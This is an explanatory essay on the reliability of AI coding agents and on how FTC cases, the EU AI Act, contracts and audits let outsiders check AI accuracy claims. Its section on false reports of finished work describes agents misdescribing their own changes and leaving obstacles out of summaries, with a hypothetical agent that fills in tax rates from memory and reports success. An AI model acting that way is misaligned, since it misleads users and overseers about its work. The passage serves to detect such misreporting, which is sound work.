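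Good tests also let an agent try again until it succeeds. Suppose an agent rewrites a file correctly 60% of the time, and the tests catch 95% of the faulty versions. If it keeps trying until a version passes, about 97% of the accepted files will be correct (0.6 / 0.62). An agent that often fails on a single try can therefore produce a large working program. But in a project of 1,000 files, about 32 would still contain a mistake the tests missed.

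This explains how agents can rewrite Bun and still score below 50% on FrontierCode, where much of the difficulty is working out what the user wants. It also limits what the rewrites show about reliability. Tests written for the old version may not cover speed, memory use or rare inputs, and a faithful copy reproduces the old program's bugs. Engineers are also more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned. Both companies have a commercial interest, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025. Comparing serious bug reports per month before and after each switch would measure reliability better than the size of the job does.

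### False reports of finished work

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did, and many people read only that. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite one study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, and another in which agents occasionally misdescribed their own changes.

OpenAI found a related problem in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests, the models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It also reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who use the models outside Codex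 may not get that benefit.

Tests may not reveal that an AI agent left a problem out of its report. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a shop's tax rates from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet is missing. The agent fills in rates from memory and reports that it has updated them, without mentioning the missing spreadsheet. If the tests check only that each rate is a number between 0 and 100, they will pass even if the rates are wrong.

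A reviewer can catch most of these cases with a few habits:

1. Compare the request with the changed lines, item by item, before reading the agent's summary.
2. Run the tests on a clean copy of the project, and look for tests that the agent deleted, skipped or weakened.
3. Undo the fix and run the new tests again. At least one should now fail, as in SWE-bench. If they all still pass, they don't test the fix.
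4. Search the record of the agent's commands for errors, missing files and refused permissions, and check that the summary mentions every one that affected the result.

The fourth habit would expose the missing spreadsheet if the harness keeps a full record. The agent's own account of its work can't replace that record.

A tester can measure how often an agent fails to report obstacles by deliberately removing a file it needs and checking whether it mentions the problem. A company could publish the omission rate as a share of either blocked tasks or all tasks. If an agent meets an obstacle in 10% of its tasks and fails to mention one obstacle in five, its omission rate is 20% of blocked tasks but only 2% of all tasks. Distinguishing a 20% omission rate from a 10% rate among blocked tasks takes about 200 blocked tasks per model. A tester who relied on naturally occurring obstacles would need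 about 2,000 ordinary tasks to collect that many.

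## What laws, contracts and audits let outsiders demand

Readers can't make a company measure and publish how often its agents fail to report obstacles, or provide the missing details behind a hallucination rate. American regulators can require a company to have evidence for what it advertises, and European regulators will soon be able to require some companies to declare how accurate their systems are. Large customers and auditors can sometimes see the evidence itself, if the company agrees.

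### The duty to have evidence

In the United States, an advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and it treats a claim without a reasonable basis as deceptive even if the claim might turn out to be true. The evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing it. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the advertiser must have those tests.

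The company doesn't have to publish its evidence, though, and private citizens can't sue under the Act. A competitor can sue under another federal law, the Lanham Act, but usually has to prove that the claim is false, not just unsupported. If the claim is based on an internal benchmark, proving that would be difficult until a court ordered the company to hand over its test records.

It is also unclear how much testing an AI company needs to do. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and expects them to require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

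### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company had no competent and reliable evidence for that figure when it made the claim. The model behind the tool had learned to classify academic writing, but customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, it was right only about 53% of the time.

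Comparing the 53% score with a coin toss isn't enough to judge the tool, because the score may cover only AI-written text. If it does, a tool that labelled everything "AI" would score 100% on the same test. An editor also needs to know how often the tool labels human writing as AI, which the FTC's notice doesn't report. The notice also omits who ran the test and how many texts they used.

The proposed settlement had nine provisions and did not include a fine. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence. The most useful provision for outsiders requires Workado to describe the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim. The FTC later voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which binds only Workado.

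### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

The Texas case against Pieces Technologies is the closest precedent for a dispute over a hallucination rate. Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Four major Texas hospitals had given it patients' data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or less than one per 100,000. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the attorney general alleged that these figures were inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

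The advertised rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is measured against. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, there would be about 54 in total. If the rate was per claim, and each summary contained 20 claims, there would be about 1,080. Both numbers also depend on who decides what counts as severe.

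Supporting a claim of such a low rate takes a lot of evidence. By the rule of 3/n, a tester would have to check 300,000 items without finding one severe hallucination to show that the rate is probably below 0.001%. At two minutes per item, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

In the settlement, Pieces agreed that for five years it will either disclose the definition and calculation method of any metric it advertises or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Disclosure is better for outsiders because they can judge the method themselves instead of trusting an auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations that could harm patients.

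Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

### Cases from 2026

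Regulators continue to bring cases over exaggerated AI claims, often called AI-washing. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 such FTC cases since 2024. Seven of the latest eight involved marketing to other businesses, so the FTC, though known for protecting consumers, may also help companies that buy AI software.

Most of these cases involve products that didn't do what the seller claimed at all. In May the FTC acted against three companies over an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists (DiResta, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, 2026). The companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000. In another recent case, Air AI accepted an $18 million judgment over claims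 about its products' performance and the income buyers could expect.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own watchdog, has handled cases about specific accuracy figures. In one, it looked into Kami Vision's advertising for a fall-detection camera, which promised "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". But 99% accuracy doesn't mean there will be no false alerts. If the camera checked for a fall once a minute and was wrong 1% of the time, it would raise about 14 false alarms on a day when nobody fell. Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* reports that Kami Vision stopped selling the system and dropped the claims, so NAD never ruled on the figure.

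In August, NAD ruled on a similar claim by SafelyYou, which sells fall detection to care homes. The company advertised that its system detects falls "with over 99% accuracy". BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that NAD accepted the figure but told SafelyYou to disclose that it came from a single study. NAD also told SafelyYou to drop the claim of "industry-leading" reliability because the company had no reliable comparison with competitors. SafelyYou agreed to comply.

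The company submitted an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* (2026). But calculating a detection rate also requires counting the falls the system missed, for example by having people watch all the video from a sample of rooms. NAD's public summary doesn't explain how the analysis counted missed falls, and only subscribers can read the full decision.

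It is hard to see why NAD rejected the general claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls" but accepted that it was proven to reduce falls by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve". The second claim covers only SafelyYou's customers, but it is still a claim about cause and effect. Kilpatrick points out that SafelyYou's own report said its data could not show cause and effect.

None of these cases concerned an error rate published by a leading developer of language models, though these companies do face legal action over other matters. In October, eight states sued OpenAI for marketing ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The same month, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It could use the same kind of subpoena to ask for the number of test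 items and the settings behind a hallucination rate.

### When a wrong answer becomes deception

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that is directly relevant to hallucination rates. DiResta explains that a wrong answer would not by itself break the law, but a company could deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. A true claim could also mislead if readers misunderstood it, as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations may have done.

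However, the FTC (2026) presented the proposal mainly as a response to companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological ends, and argued that it could override state laws that push companies to do so. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The group wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers.

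Their objection is strongest where the FTC would have to decide which answers are objective. It applies much less to an advertised error rate, which the agency can compare with the company's own test. The agency could do this without the new statement, as it did with Workado.

The FTC's power has limits too. In spring 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an FTC false-advertising order in a ruling about the agency's in-house process for deciding such cases, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). The agency can still sue in court, and companies can still agree to settle.

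### Laws that require an accuracy figure

The European Union's AI Act requires more than having evidence. Under *Article 15*, providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level, with the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The systems must also perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

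The article doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe a metric, and the choice of metric can make a poor system look good. If 5% of the applicants for a job are suitable, a program that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. An employer would learn much more from the share of suitable applicants the program rejects and the share of unsuitable ones it accepts. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually settle which metrics to use.

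These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review (2026) reports. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028. Even then, the figure will go to the organisations that use the system, and a rejected job applicant may never see it.

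The Act doesn't class a general chatbot as high-risk just because people ask it important questions. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Article 53 requires their developers to document how they tested a model and the results, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. These rules don't require developers to tell the public how often their models are wrong.

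The United States apparently has no general law that requires AI developers to reach or publish a level of accuracy. California's 2025 law on frontier models bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That ban would not normally cover a false hallucination rate. Colorado revised its AI law in May 2026, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC objects that the law could make AI companies liable for discrimination, which is a different problem from inaccuracy.

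Some older laws cover accuracy in particular industries. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance, requires agencies that compile credit reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. That duty applies whether an agency uses clerks or a language model.

### What contracts hide and what they can require

Software companies have sometimes used contracts to stop customers from publishing test results. In the 1980s the database company Oracle objected to a benchmark by the computer scientist David DeWitt, and it later barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Lawyers call such terms DeWitt clauses. AI companies seem to tolerate tests of their public products, since Artificial Analysis and Vals AI regularly publish unflattering scores for the leading language models. Testers should still read the terms first, because a company can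 close their account.

Contracts matter more when the tester needs access to something that isn't public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence what an outsider tests, when they test it, and what becomes public, as they did with the evidence in METR's risk report.

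Letting companies withdraw from a study, as Vals AI's first legal study did, can greatly change the results. Suppose ten products have error rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the five worst withdraw, the average of the published rates falls to 3%. A tester can reduce this problem by naming the companies that withdrew.

Large customers can negotiate contracts that hold a company to a standard of reliability. A hospital that buys summarising software already has patient records, so it can test the product on real cases without asking the company for its secret test questions. The contract could define an error, specify how to calculate the error rate, and entitle the hospital to a refund if the rate exceeds an agreed limit.

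Suppose the company promises that no more than 2% of summaries will contain a serious error, and the hospital checks 1,000 chosen at random. If the true rate is 2%, the hospital should expect about 20 summaries with serious errors, with a standard error of about 4.4. It would find 28 or more only about one time in twenty, so 28 or more would be a reasonable trigger for a refund. The contract should also require the company to announce model updates, since the hospital would need to check a new sample after each one.

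### What an audit could add

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors routinely examine the leading AI companies. The auditors would use non-public information to verify what a company says about safety and security, and to judge its practices against relevant standards. Depending on the audit, they might inspect a model's internals, read training records, review internal decisions and interview staff.

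The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and mainly draw conclusions about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

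The proposal only partly covers accuracy. It includes harm from a system with an "unreliable performance profile", and Brundage and colleagues give false medical information and buggy code as examples of failures that developers need to prevent. But a high score on a mathematics test isn't a safety claim, so an auditor following the proposal might never check it.

The levels would still be useful for accuracy claims. To check a published hallucination rate, a low-level auditor might rerun the test with the questions and model that the company supplied. At a higher level, the auditor might read the logs of every run, including unpublished ones, to find out whether the company had published only the best of ten runs. Only an auditor who could rule out deception could be sure that the company had not prepared a special version of the model.

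Two other parts of the proposal would suit accuracy claims well. Auditors could choose their own metrics instead of only checking the company's. Their conclusions would also expire when the conditions they were based on changed, which Brundage and colleagues say can happen within days or weeks. An audit of GPT-5.5 Instant in April, for example, would not have covered its May update.

### Should audits be compulsory?

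The argument for compulsory audits is that a company expecting a bad result can refuse a voluntary one. Brundage and colleagues add that companies have good reasons to keep many details secret, so asking them to publish more can't solve the whole problem. They want governments to clarify the insurance rules for AI risks and to require audits of the AI systems that governments buy, especially for health and defence, but their eight recommended next steps don't include a general legal duty to have an audit.

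One objection to requiring audits of every developer is the cost. A large developer can afford months of work by specialists, but a small one may not, so the requirement could protect the biggest companies from competition. There are also few qualified auditors. If a law increased demand faster than the profession could grow, companies might pass superficial audits and advertise the certificates. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms.

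Confidentiality seems easier to handle. Financial auditors and security testers already see companies' secrets under strict agreements, and Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot showed that a tester can sometimes run a test without seeing the model's weights.

The hardest problem is that companies usually pay their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a common fund that all developers pay into and a third party uses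 to assign auditors. Brundage's institute, AVERI, has an interest in greater demand for audits.

Checking one accuracy figure would take far less work than a full audit. A company could give an auditor the questions, answers and marks from its test under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could regrade 300 randomly chosen answers, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. If all 300 marks were right, the share of wrong marks in the whole test would probably be below 1%. That might be good enough to check a claimed error rate of 4%, but the auditor would need to regrade several thousand answers to check a claim of 0.5%.
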